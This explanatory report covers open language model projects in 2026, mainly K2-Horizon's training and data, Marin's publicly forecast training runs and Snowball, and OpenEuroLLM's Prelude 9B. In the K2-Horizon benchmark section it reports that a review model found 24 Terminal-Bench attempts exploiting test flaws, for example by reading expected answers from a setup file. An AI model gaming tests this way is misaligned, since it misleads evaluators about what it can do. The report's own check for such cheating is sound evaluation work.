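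Later training stages bring the largest model's total to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed the Swiss team achieved on similar chips, that would take 2.2 million chip-hours, or $4.4 million at Ai2's assumed price of $2 an hour. The real cost was probably higher, since mixtures of experts tend to use chips less efficiently. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and generating synthetic text.

The four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models were trained on the same text in the same order, as were the 7B and 32B models, so outsiders can compare sizes and designs on the same data. IFM started training the largest model before its data was ready, then changed the mixture about halfway through so that the overall mix would match that of the other models.

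Training the largest model was also unstable. Its prediction error kept jumping, and IFM had to roll training back 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest. At one point, the training system restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and the run recovered only after restarting from an earlier one.

IFM's most promising design change was extending mixtures of experts to attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier words, in the 36B-A4B model. Mixtures of experts usually save computation in a different part of the layer. The model scored within a few points of the 32B model on every benchmark in the paper, with about a seventh of the pretraining compute. It also has ordinary experts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new design contributed. The 375B model doesn't use the new design.

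### Ten trillion tokens written by models

IFM's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text. These are the largest parts:

| Text | Model that wrote it | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to mathematics problems | Qwen3-32B | 800 |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | GPT-OSS-120B | 424 |
| Qwen's solutions rewritten as study guides | GPT-OSS-120B | 566 |
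| Qwen's solutions rewritten as dialogues | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,500 |
| Programming tasks solved with written-out reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 761 |
| Programming tasks with the answer only | GPT-OSS-120B | 790 |
| Reports, plans and arguments based on web pages | GPT-OSS-120B | 3,180 |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B generated about 90 percent of the text in this table, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated the rest. The corpus also contains web pages that NVIDIA had already rephrased or translated with models, so it probably includes more machine-written text than IFM's 10 trillion tokens.

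A model that writes trillions of tokens tends to repeat itself, and IFM worked mainly on preventing that. For programming, IFM combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms with a random piece of real code and random settings for difficulty, style and subject. GPT-OSS-120B turned these combinations into 259 million tasks. For the reports and plans, IFM built a search engine over 994 million web documents. It retrieved eight documents for each of about six million questions and had the model use them to write, for example, a legal memorandum or a lesson plan.

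IFM measured repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The final version of the web-based material shrank only slightly more than natural text.

IFM did not check most of the answers. It argues that a long solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. The finished models score well in mathematics, so training on unchecked text can work. Finding out whether it works better than training on checked text would take a second training run.

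IFM chose its data mixture by extrapolating from small models. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture rich in instructions and worked answers averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and one rich in web text averaged 36.6. IFM then trained 33 small models on each candidate mixture and used the trend to predict scores at 31 billion parameters. It now expected the web-heavy mixture to score slightly higher, at 57.4 against 55.1. IFM used that mixture and never trained the alternatives at full size, so the prediction remains untested.

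### Learning to work as an agent

Mid-training added 1.9 trillion tokens and raised the amount of text the larger models can handle at once from about 8,000 to 524,000 tokens. IFM mixed in records of agents at work from the start of this stage, whereas developers usually wait until post-training to add them.

Much of this material came from pull requests on GitHub, in which programmers propose changes to a project's code. IFM kept the real code and used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a larger Alibaba model, to write reasoning that might have led to each change. The same model also attempted coding tasks drawn from pull requests, producing 2.3 million records of an agent at work. Every record placed the project in a folder called "workspace", and K2-Horizon learned to look for that folder. When the project was in a different folder during a test, the model's success rate fell by 40 percent. IFM varied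 the folder names in the last stage.

For reinforcement learning, IFM trained five copies of the 375B model separately, one each for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then combined their weights into one model, which took minutes. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the combined model scored 68, compared with 59 before reinforcement learning and 62.5 for the search specialist. On τ³-Banking, a customer service test, it scored 19.5, up from 11 but below the tool-use specialist's 24.

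IFM finished by training the combined model to imitate other models' work, using 330 billion tokens. Most of the examples came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both only weeks old. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 37.8 to 46.1, and imitation raised it to 70.2.

The transcripts suggest that part of the gain reflects familiarity with how this test works rather than a general improvement in programming. The earlier model often kept interrupting slow commands because its training data contained almost no examples of waiting. In the new examples, the agent waited 70 percent of the time when nothing had changed on the screen, and K2-Horizon learned to do the same.

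### Strong at using tools, weaker in science

IFM compared its largest model with four open-weight ones. GDPval-AA is a rating, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 23 | 40 | 23 | 55 | 41 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,162 | 1,234 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
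| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

K2-Horizon beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test here with less than half the active parameters. It was close to GLM-5.2 in office work and customer service, but well behind in science. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the other models' scores come from Artificial Analysis where available and otherwise from IFM's own tests.

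The choice of comparison models favors K2-Horizon. *K2-Horizon* calls the largest model, at 375B parameters, the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks, but that comparison omits Qwen 3.8 27B, which Alibaba had released by mid-August. Another table in the same paper includes Qwen's scores, which are higher than the 375B model's on six of the nine measures that both tables report, including Terminal-Bench (79.8 to 70.2) and τ³-Banking (48.0 to 34.0).

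IFM also used GPT-5.6 Sol to check its model's 500 successful Terminal-Bench attempts for cheating. The review flagged 24 as exploiting flaws in the test, for instance by reading the expected answer in a setup file. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2 to 66.9.

### About six months behind closed models

On release day, Artificial Analysis gave the largest model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 the day before, behind two Claude models, so K2-Horizon was at least 15 points below the leaders.

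The score of 47 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August. The next version came out on 4 September, a day after K2-Horizon. The same model scores 31 on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*.

The dates when closed models first reached each score are better known for version 4.1, so K2-Horizon's score needs converting to that version. Willison noted that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 and 53 in mid-August. If the same two-point difference applies to K2-Horizon, its score of 47 corresponds to about 45 on version 4.1.

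GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored 51, so a closed model had passed 45 by then. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, scored 44 and was only 2.2 months behind the first closed model at that level. The first closed model to match K2-Horizon was therefore probably GPT-5.4 or one released in the few weeks before it.

Counting from GPT-5.4, K2-Horizon's lag is 182 days, or six months. An earlier closed model could make it closer to seven.

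GLM-5.2 was probably the first open-weight model at this level. When it came out on 16 June, the best earlier open-weight models scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If GLM-5.2 was the first, the six months from GPT-5.4 to K2-Horizon split into 103 days before its release and 79 days after. The second period is short partly because IFM could train on the output of Chinese models within weeks of their release.

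### The data came later

The six-month figure is right only if K2-Horizon was fully open from the first day. MBZUAI (2026) said it was, and that every model came with weights, code, training data and methodology. Eric Xing, the university's president and IFM's founder, said in a statement that "open source is much more than open weights".

Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked the next day and found the weights but not the data. The model pages linked to two datasets, for pretraining and mid-training, but the server denied access to both. According to the 7B model's page, its data and checkpoints were already public, but according to the 375B model's page, its checkpoints, data and training code "will be released".

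By November IFM had published most of what it promised. Its paper links to 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. The data must have become available between 4 September and the end of November. If a model counts as fully open only once others can download its data, the lag behind GPT-5.4 was six to nine months.

Some of the training data is still missing from IFM's release:

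- **Public datasets from other organisations.** IFM names the collections it used, including several from NVIDIA, but doesn't redistribute them. Anyone repeating the training has to get them from their publishers.
- **Text in languages other than English.** This is about 7 percent of the pretraining mixture. IFM lists the sources but doesn't share its prepared version.
- **Mid-training and post-training data.** IFM's pipelines and public datasets supplied 1.17 trillion tokens for these stages. IFM released the programs that made its own share, so that others can generate similar data.

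### Could another group rebuild it?

A group with enough chips could come close to repeating the pretraining. The synthetic text is a fixed collection that anyone can download, so the group would not need to generate it again with GPT-OSS-120B. It could check whether its run was on course by comparing it with the published checkpoints and logs.

The later stages would be harder to repeat. A group would have to run Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate new examples, which would differ from IFM's. Some of IFM's tasks used live websites that will change, and others came from commercial suppliers. The 330 billion tokens of imitation raised the Terminal-Bench score so much that a second group might repeat the pretraining faithfully and still get a noticeably different agent. But the companies behind those three models can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so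 the method should remain usable.

Neither route would reproduce K2-Horizon from scratch, because the companies behind these models keep their training data secret. K2-Horizon therefore fails Project Greenhouse's rule that everything upstream of a model must be public. The exception that Lin and colleagues considered for fixed datasets could cover IFM's pretraining text, but not the data for its later stages, because outsiders have to generate that data again.

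The same dependence weakens the claim of sovereignty. Emirates7 describes the current K2 Think as "fully sovereign" and trained only on data that the institute curated. But the institute didn't write all the data it curated. GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the answers in the post-training data that IFM released with K2-V2, the model K2 Think is built on.

K2-Horizon may also depend indirectly on closed models. IFM found that many of the models it used identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and it removed those examples. The makers of these models may have trained them on output from Claude or ChatGPT, though the models could also have learned this from the many chatbot conversations copied onto the web.

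IFM has tried to get better examples from these models than they produce unaided. In one experiment, a model solved 54 percent of about 169,000 tasks, mostly in programming. IFM then let it retry the failures with hints about what to check from a second model that could see the correct solution. The share solved rose to 73 percent, though some of the improvement may have come just from retrying. The method works only for tasks with known solutions. If companies stopped releasing weights, IFM could keep using the models it has, but for harder tasks it would need new teacher models or have to rely more on its own reinforcement learning.

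## Marin, a large model trained in public view

The Institute of Foundation Models published K2-Horizon's weights first and its training data later. Marin, an American project, publishes most of its work before it has a model to release. Outsiders can follow its experiments live and read about the ones that fail. They can also see the team's forecast of a large run's results before it starts.

Marin used donated computing time to pretrain its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, and finished on 5 November 2026. A week earlier it had released a much smaller model, Snowball, which the team thinks is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size.

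### From one engineer to ten

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. They wanted to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a fully open one. Marin 8B equalled or beat the Llama model on 16 of 19 tests of base models (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Meta had released its model in July 2024, ten months before Stanford announced Marin.

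The team improvised much of the training. Marin's retrospective on the 8B model describes phases that nobody had planned. After 11.1 trillion tokens, the team was still adding datasets, some of which had just been released.

Improvising worked less well for the next model, Marin 32B. On most days "there was just one person keeping the run moving", according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The run began on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. After about 70,000 training steps, the loss, or prediction error, became unstable, and the team had to change the network's attention layers mid-run. The team finished training on a stable block of older chips.

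In 2025 Marin moved to Open Athena, a non-profit that David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher and two others founded in 2024 to bring advanced AI to universities. Marin had one full-time employee when it moved and ten by September 2026.

### Publishing before the result is known

*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) calls the project an "open lab". Researchers begin each experiment by posting its goal and hypothesis on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They submit the exact settings as code, which outsiders can review. Once the run starts, anyone can follow its measurements on a live chart.

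BigScience trained a model in public before Marin did. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) points out that BigScience published BLOOM's logs during training in 2022, and that later projects such as Pythia and OLMo released data, logs and checkpoints. Marin differs in working openly by default, from the first hypothesis onwards, rather than treating openness as part of a release.

Training in public gives other groups a head start. The design, code and data recipe of Marin's 535B model were public in August 2026, so another group could have begun copying them more than two months before pretraining ended. Other groups can also learn from Marin's failed experiments and skip some of their own exploratory work.

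Open Athena also doesn't hold results back for peer review. Gonzalo Benegas, who works on its DNA models, says this lets it share knowledge faster than universities do (Bushwick, 2026, *Meet Our Team*). The drawback is that outsiders get a working record, much of it spread across GitHub discussions, charts and chat messages, rather than a finished account. Open Athena has built a tool to help people search this material.

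### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A bad setting in a large run can waste months of computing, so Marin tests its methods on small models and extrapolates. To do this it relies on a scaling law. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, a model's loss falls predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and its compute. In its simplest form, the law is

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

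where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from small runs. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that researchers can extend to larger runs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by 11 percent.

Marin tested the method with Delphi, a set of models it published in May 2026. The team first trained models of several sizes, each with the same small compute budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A larger model trains on fewer tokens within the same budget, so a mid-sized model reaches the lowest loss. The team repeated this with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, fitted a curve to the best result at each budget and extended it to 10²³ FLOP.

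Marin then published its forecast of the loss and trained a model with the amount of compute the forecast assumed, using 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The run was about 300 times larger than any used to make the forecast.

This is stronger evidence than a curve drawn afterwards because the forecast was registered before the run. A team that publishes only after a run can adjust its curve to fit the result or leave out forecasts that missed.

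A small percentage error in loss also corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in compute. If b is 0.05, a 0.2 percent error in loss is equivalent to having about 4 percent more or less compute, and a 1 percent error is equivalent to about 20 percent. Delphi's forecast was therefore very accurate, while one "within 1 percent" is useful but much less precise.

Loss is also easier to predict than test scores. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. To predict scores, forecasters therefore have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* found in tests of five model families.

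Marin forecasts test scores in two steps. It first predicts a smoother measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, and then uses results from other developers' models to convert that measure into a score. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, scores on harder tests stay close to chance even while these probabilities improve, so scores from small runs would be little help in forecasting on their own.

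Neither method covers the whole of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An accurate loss forecast is therefore weak evidence of how the finished model will compare with competing models.

### Theoretical and realised savings

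Delphi's models are dense, but in spring 2026 Marin trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. The run had the same compute budget as the largest Delphi model. Before training began, the team preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252, and the final loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

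Hall puts the mixture of experts' gain over Delphi's dense recipe at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice. The theoretical figure compares how much arithmetic each design needs for the same result, while the practical figure also accounts for how fast that arithmetic ran on the TPU v4 chips Marin used. Together they imply that the mixture of experts did its arithmetic at about 54 percent of the dense model's speed.

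Much of the lost speed comes from moving data. Each token has to travel to its chosen experts, which may be on other chips, and the results have to return. The chips can also waste time on padding (empty slots that keep every expert's workload the same size). For a group with a fixed number of chips and a deadline, 3.6 is therefore the more useful figure, though it could be higher or lower on other machines.

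The table lists Marin's registered forecasts.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 0.63 | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2 percent |
| 129B-A16B | 1 | 1 × 10²³ | Within 1 percent |
| Snowball 67B-A2B | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1 percent |
| 535B-A23B | 18 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | On course in early September |

### The 535B run

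Marin started its largest training run in the second half of August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu reports a compute budget of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly more than the largest K2-Horizon model used and less than half of what the 70B Apertus model used.

The new 535B model has almost 17 times as many parameters as Marin 32B but took only a little more than twice the compute. The team says that Snowball took a tenth of the compute of Marin 32B, which implies about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Marin 32B. Any improvement beyond what the extra compute provides has to come from the more efficient design, better data and better settings.

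#### Fitting the model on the chips

Marin had 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. During training, each parameter takes up 16 bytes of memory for its value and the extra numbers used to update it. A 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 tebibytes (about 8.6 trillion bytes), but one chip holds only 185 gibibytes, so the team had to spread the model across many chips.

The Marin team first planned to give each chip a share of the weights and have the chips gather the rest whenever they needed them. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the largest model that would fit in one rack this way had 360 billion parameters. Using more than one rack would have been slow, because chips in the same rack exchange data 18 times faster than chips in different racks.

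About 97 percent of that model's weights were in its experts, so the team kept the experts in place and sent the tokens to them, a method called expert parallelism. This freed enough memory for a model about 50 percent larger with the same number of active parameters.

With this method, each expert could accept only a fixed number of tokens at a time, and the program dropped any excess. It dropped 3.4 percent of the assignments of tokens to experts. In earlier tests, that share had risen from about 7 to 40 percent when the team increased the text length from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens, so the team began the run with short texts and extended them later.

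The chips reached 21.5 percent of their theoretical top speed. Dial (2026) says in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team asked every week whether another week of tuning would give a better model by December than launching immediately.

#### Open data that can disappear

The training text came from 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of it came from Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and an EU-funded language project, so Marin depended heavily on what other open groups had collected. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion tokens from documents that contained passages from test questions.

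The Marin team then sorted the documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality, giving 200 groups. To decide how often to use each group, the team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict which mixture would work best, according to Held (2026) in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*.

Marin publishes the programs that download and process its training text but doesn't keep its own public copy of the text. If a dataset's creator removes something, anyone who runs the programs later won't get it. Held cites a large collection of code that Hugging Face updates whenever programmers ask it to remove their work. He accepts that this makes an exact rerun impossible because it leaves creators in control of their data. Another group could still train a very similar model, as long as the largest datasets stay available.

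#### Small runs as an early warning

Before the main run, Marin trained four models with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, which took about 1 percent of the final run's compute. The team used them to forecast the large model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from many sources, and published the forecast.

The small runs also exposed faults. In one test, raising a single learning rate by 20 percent made the largest disturbance in training about ten times worse. In another, the loss rose sharply after long training because some of the model's outputs kept growing, so the team retained a penalty that limits them. Dial also describes a calculation error that a three-month run would probably have hit, although it appeared only once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten.

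The team kept the design close to those of its two earlier mixture-of-experts models, because both had trained without any sudden jumps in loss. Dial reasoned that a model meant for research keeps most of its value if it turns out slightly weaker than hoped, but has little value if the run fails.

On 3 September, Hall described the run as "almost boringly well" behaved and in line with the forecast. Hardware failed occasionally, but the system recovered by itself. About four-fifths of the training was still to come at that point.

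The final loss is a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi's was, because the team updated the data mixture and changed how the model sends tokens to experts partway through the run. Open Athena had said that it would keep improving the model and called its forecast a lower bound on performance (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)). These improvements could therefore explain a better result than forecast, but a worse one would be clear evidence against the law.

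Pretraining ended on 5 November, almost four weeks before the planned 1 December finish. Four days later, Dial published the full loss curve and the reasoning behind each part of the design. By then the team had extended the training context length to 65,000 tokens.

The remaining step was post-training. Marin intends to use the model as a base for instruction tuning and for its first large reinforcement learning runs. Most rival models have already had both, so the base model alone would be a poor measure of how far Marin lags in capability.

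### Snowball and its place among similar models

Marin practiced post-training on Snowball, a mixture of experts with 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. It trained Snowball on 10 trillion tokens, far more than would minimize loss for the same training compute, because a model with few active parameters takes little compute to run and so suits reinforcement learning. The base model beat Marin 32B on the set of tests used for Marin 32B, with a tenth of the training compute.

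Good public data for reinforcement learning is scarce, and the free software for it is less mature than what the leading companies use. Some other new laboratories buy private data and build private tools. Marin adapted two open-source programs and published the result.

The team produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The one it released on 29 October, v0.1, descends from a family tree of 14 models, according to Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*. The team used four methods to get from one to the next:

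- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples
- reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check
- final-token preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer one next token to another at a given point in a text
- merging, which combines the weights of several models.

Most versions got worse on at least one test even when they improved overall. If a report showed only the released model, other groups wouldn't see this and might give up on a promising method after the first bad score.

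Snowball was also the first Marin model to receive substantial help from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. For example, Donghyun Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and built a version of Snowball specialised for programming. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany trained the model to correct its mistakes.

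The team ranked Snowball against similar models on each test in its published evaluation policy and averaged the ranks. Snowball averaged 8.13, slightly better than the 8.93 of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Feuer therefore calls Snowball "GPT-OSS-level" and puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

The ranking is too imprecise to support much more than that. Marin used a standard statistical test in which two models differ reliably only if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

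CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of models, N is the number of tests, and q is a constant that depends on k and on how much certainty the researchers want. In Snowball's comparison, the critical difference (CD) was 4.14, and the gap in average rank between Snowball and GPT-OSS was only 0.8, so the test can't show which is better. It also can't separate Snowball from any model with an average rank between about 4 and 12.3. Halving the critical difference would take four times as many tests.

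OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, almost 15 months before Snowball, which fits the upper end of the nine-to-fifteen-month range. The lower end would make Snowball about as good as a model from late January 2026. But the ranking is too uncertain to rule out that Snowball is noticeably better or worse than GPT-OSS, so the true lag could fall outside the range.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a similar size. In a second comparison, Feuer names the version of GPT-OSS with about 20 billion parameters. Snowball has more than three times as many parameters in total but uses fewer of them for each token, so it needs more memory and less computation.

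The second comparison adjusts the ranks for training compute. Snowball came first, with an average rank of 5.18 against 8.29 for GPT-OSS-20B, though its lead over the second-placed model was not statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind such adjustments immature. If the result holds up, Snowball's lag is due more to a small budget than to poor methods.

The estimate also does not include the lag between closed and open-weight models, and it covers only small models. K2-Horizon's smaller models came out eight weeks before Snowball, so Snowball may not have been the first fully open model at its level.

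### Training on gifts

Marin has always used other organizations' computers for its large runs. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends Google's own AI chips to researchers, supplied Marin's first 512 TPU v5e cores and later the chips for Marin 32B and Snowball. The computing for the 535B model was a gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips.

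Running 768 chips for about 11 weeks takes roughly 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for the older H100. The gift was probably worth considerably more, because GB200 chips cost more to rent and it supports Marin's computing for a whole year.

The gifts also shaped the models. Marin wrote its software for Google's TPUs and then had to adapt all of it to NVIDIA's chips before the 535B run. Huxiu reports that the team wrote its own program for expert parallelism on NVIDIA chips because it found none fast enough in JAX, the programming system it uses. Snowball's design includes compromises to suit the TPUs. The team chose the size of the largest model partly to meet the December deadline, having allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays. If something had gone badly wrong in the first quarter of the run, the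 team might have cut the number of training tokens.

Of the two donors, Google sells access to its chips, and Huang runs the company that makes the other chips. Marin's public code shows other developers how to train large models on both kinds of chip, which helps universities but could also bring the two companies customers.

A gift can speed up an open group's work sooner than a public grant can. Marin's team had the chips on 15 July, several weeks early, and finished pretraining less than four months later. But the Huang Foundation's grant covers only one year, while Ai2's OMAI project has funding for five and the Swiss team can count on a national supercomputer. Marin now has the software and experience to repeat the 535B run, but somebody would have to provide the chips again.

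## OpenEuroLLM and the national programmes of Japan and South Korea

Marin needs a new donor before it can repeat its largest run. Publicly funded programmes can plan further ahead. The European Union, Japan and South Korea each pay for one that builds language models from scratch. OpenEuroLLM, the European programme, released its first finished model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026. Japan's LLM-jp has trained a model 19 times that size and publishes training corpora. South Korea runs a contest in which company-led teams compete for government chips and data.

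OpenEuroLLM and the Japanese and South Korean programmes all trail the companies that build closed models by a wide margin. Besides catching up, they aim to produce models that work well in their own languages, develop engineers who can train them, and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Twenty partners and three years

OpenEuroLLM began on 1 February 2025 and runs for three years. Its 20 partners include universities, supercomputing centres and companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, leads it with the Finnish company AMD Silo AI. The partners set out to cover the EU's 24 official languages and those of countries negotiating to join, such as Albania, according to Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap* (2025). In *OpenEuroLLM* (2025), Hajič promised fully open-source models with "fully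 inspectable data".

The project's budget is €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The European Commission puts the EU's share at €20.65 million, and companies and national governments also contribute. Divided equally, the budget would give each partner about €620,000 a year. AMD paid $665 million for Silo AI in 2024, more than 15 times the project's budget. The budget excludes supercomputer time, which separate grants provide.

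The planned dates below come from OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*.

| Planned date | Output | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | First models | Prelude 9B out since 2 December |
| 31 July 2026 | First training data | Public except for the last phase |
| 31 July 2027 | Final training data | Not yet due |
| 31 January 2028 | Final models | 32B model at an early stage |

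Prelude came out 22 months into the project, four months later than planned. In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) still listed an 8-billion-parameter model as due by summer. In July, outsiders could already study checkpoints that the consortium was publishing from the unfinished run.

### Prelude 9B

Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* identifies the chips as NVIDIA A100s, the type BigScience used for BLOOM. Prelude's architecture closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the consortium trained the weights itself.

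By the usual formula, the run took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much compute as Olmo 3 32B and a twelfth as much as the 70B Apertus. At the speed BigScience achieved, the run would take 1.5 million chip-hours, or two months on 1,024 chips.

OpenEuroLLM's release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, gives the number of languages as 35, while its page on the model, *Prelude*, gives 36. An earlier model card lists 36 languages under 41 codes because some variants, such as the two written forms of Norwegian, have separate codes.

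English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of the training text. The other languages share about 2 trillion tokens, or just under 60 billion each on average. Their 20 percent share is smaller than in Apertus, where 40 percent of the text was not in English, but they have more than five times as many tokens as BLOOM's entire training run.

The consortium also built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. In a test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, the tokenizer used 2.12 tokens per word, against 2.31 for a version with half the vocabulary, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The same text therefore takes up about 8 percent fewer tokens, so it needs less computation and more of it fits within the model's limit.

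The large vocabulary takes up almost a quarter of the model. For every piece in the vocabulary, the model stores 4,096 numbers for reading text and another 4,096 for writing it, which adds up to 2.1 billion parameters. The same vocabulary would take up a much smaller share of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it suits the planned larger model better than this one.

#### What is still missing

OpenEuroLLM has published Prelude's weights, code, settings and training logs under the Apache 2.0 licence. During training it saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens.

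Outsiders can't yet repeat the whole run because, as of early December, the consortium was still preparing to publish the data from the last fifth of training, about 2 trillion tokens. It lowered the learning rate steadily during that phase, after keeping it constant until then.

The last phase may have a large effect despite its small size, since Olmo 3 gained much of its mathematical ability from a small amount of selected text near the end of training. Prelude will not be fully open until OpenEuroLLM releases the remaining data. K2-Horizon also fell short of full openness when it first came out.

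#### How good it is

On multilingual tests, OpenEuroLLM ranks Prelude "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated". On English tests, after removing questions that might appear in the training data, it calls the model "broadly competitive" with fully open models of similar size. The consortium chose the comparison models, which include Apertus 8B.

Prelude is still a base model, so these results don't show how far it lags behind closed models. A fair comparison requires the instruction-tuned version, which OpenEuroLLM plans to release within weeks.

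#### The 32B run

OpenEuroLLM says its next model, with 32 billion parameters, is at an early stage. If the consortium trains this model on 10 trillion tokens too, the run will require about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take seven months on 1,024 A100 chips running at BLOOM's speed, so the January 2028 deadline is realistic if the consortium can keep that many chips.

But other open groups have already released models in the new model's size class. Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025, 34 months before OpenEuroLLM's final deadline.

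### Working on borrowed supercomputers

OpenEuroLLM has no supercomputer of its own. Like many other projects, it applies for computing time from EuroHPC, the EU body behind a network of shared supercomputers. Each grant is for a set amount of time on a specific machine, to be used within a set period.

Teams may have only a short time to use the computing time they are granted. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes a grant of 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo to another language model project, to be used within two months from October 2025. Each Leonardo node has four GPUs, so the grant came to 1.2 million chip-hours, somewhat less than Prelude probably needed. To use all of it in time, the team had to keep about 820 chips running continuously. A team delayed by a bug or a late dataset can lose part of such a grant, while a group with its own machine would only finish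 later.

OpenEuroLLM's computing time also came in instalments. By June 2025 the project had 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, for use between May and November, and another 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. The grant for work towards its main models came only in December 2025, ten months after the project started. OpenEuroLLM (2025) put this grant at more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers and said the project was the first in AI to get strategic access to several EuroHPC centres.

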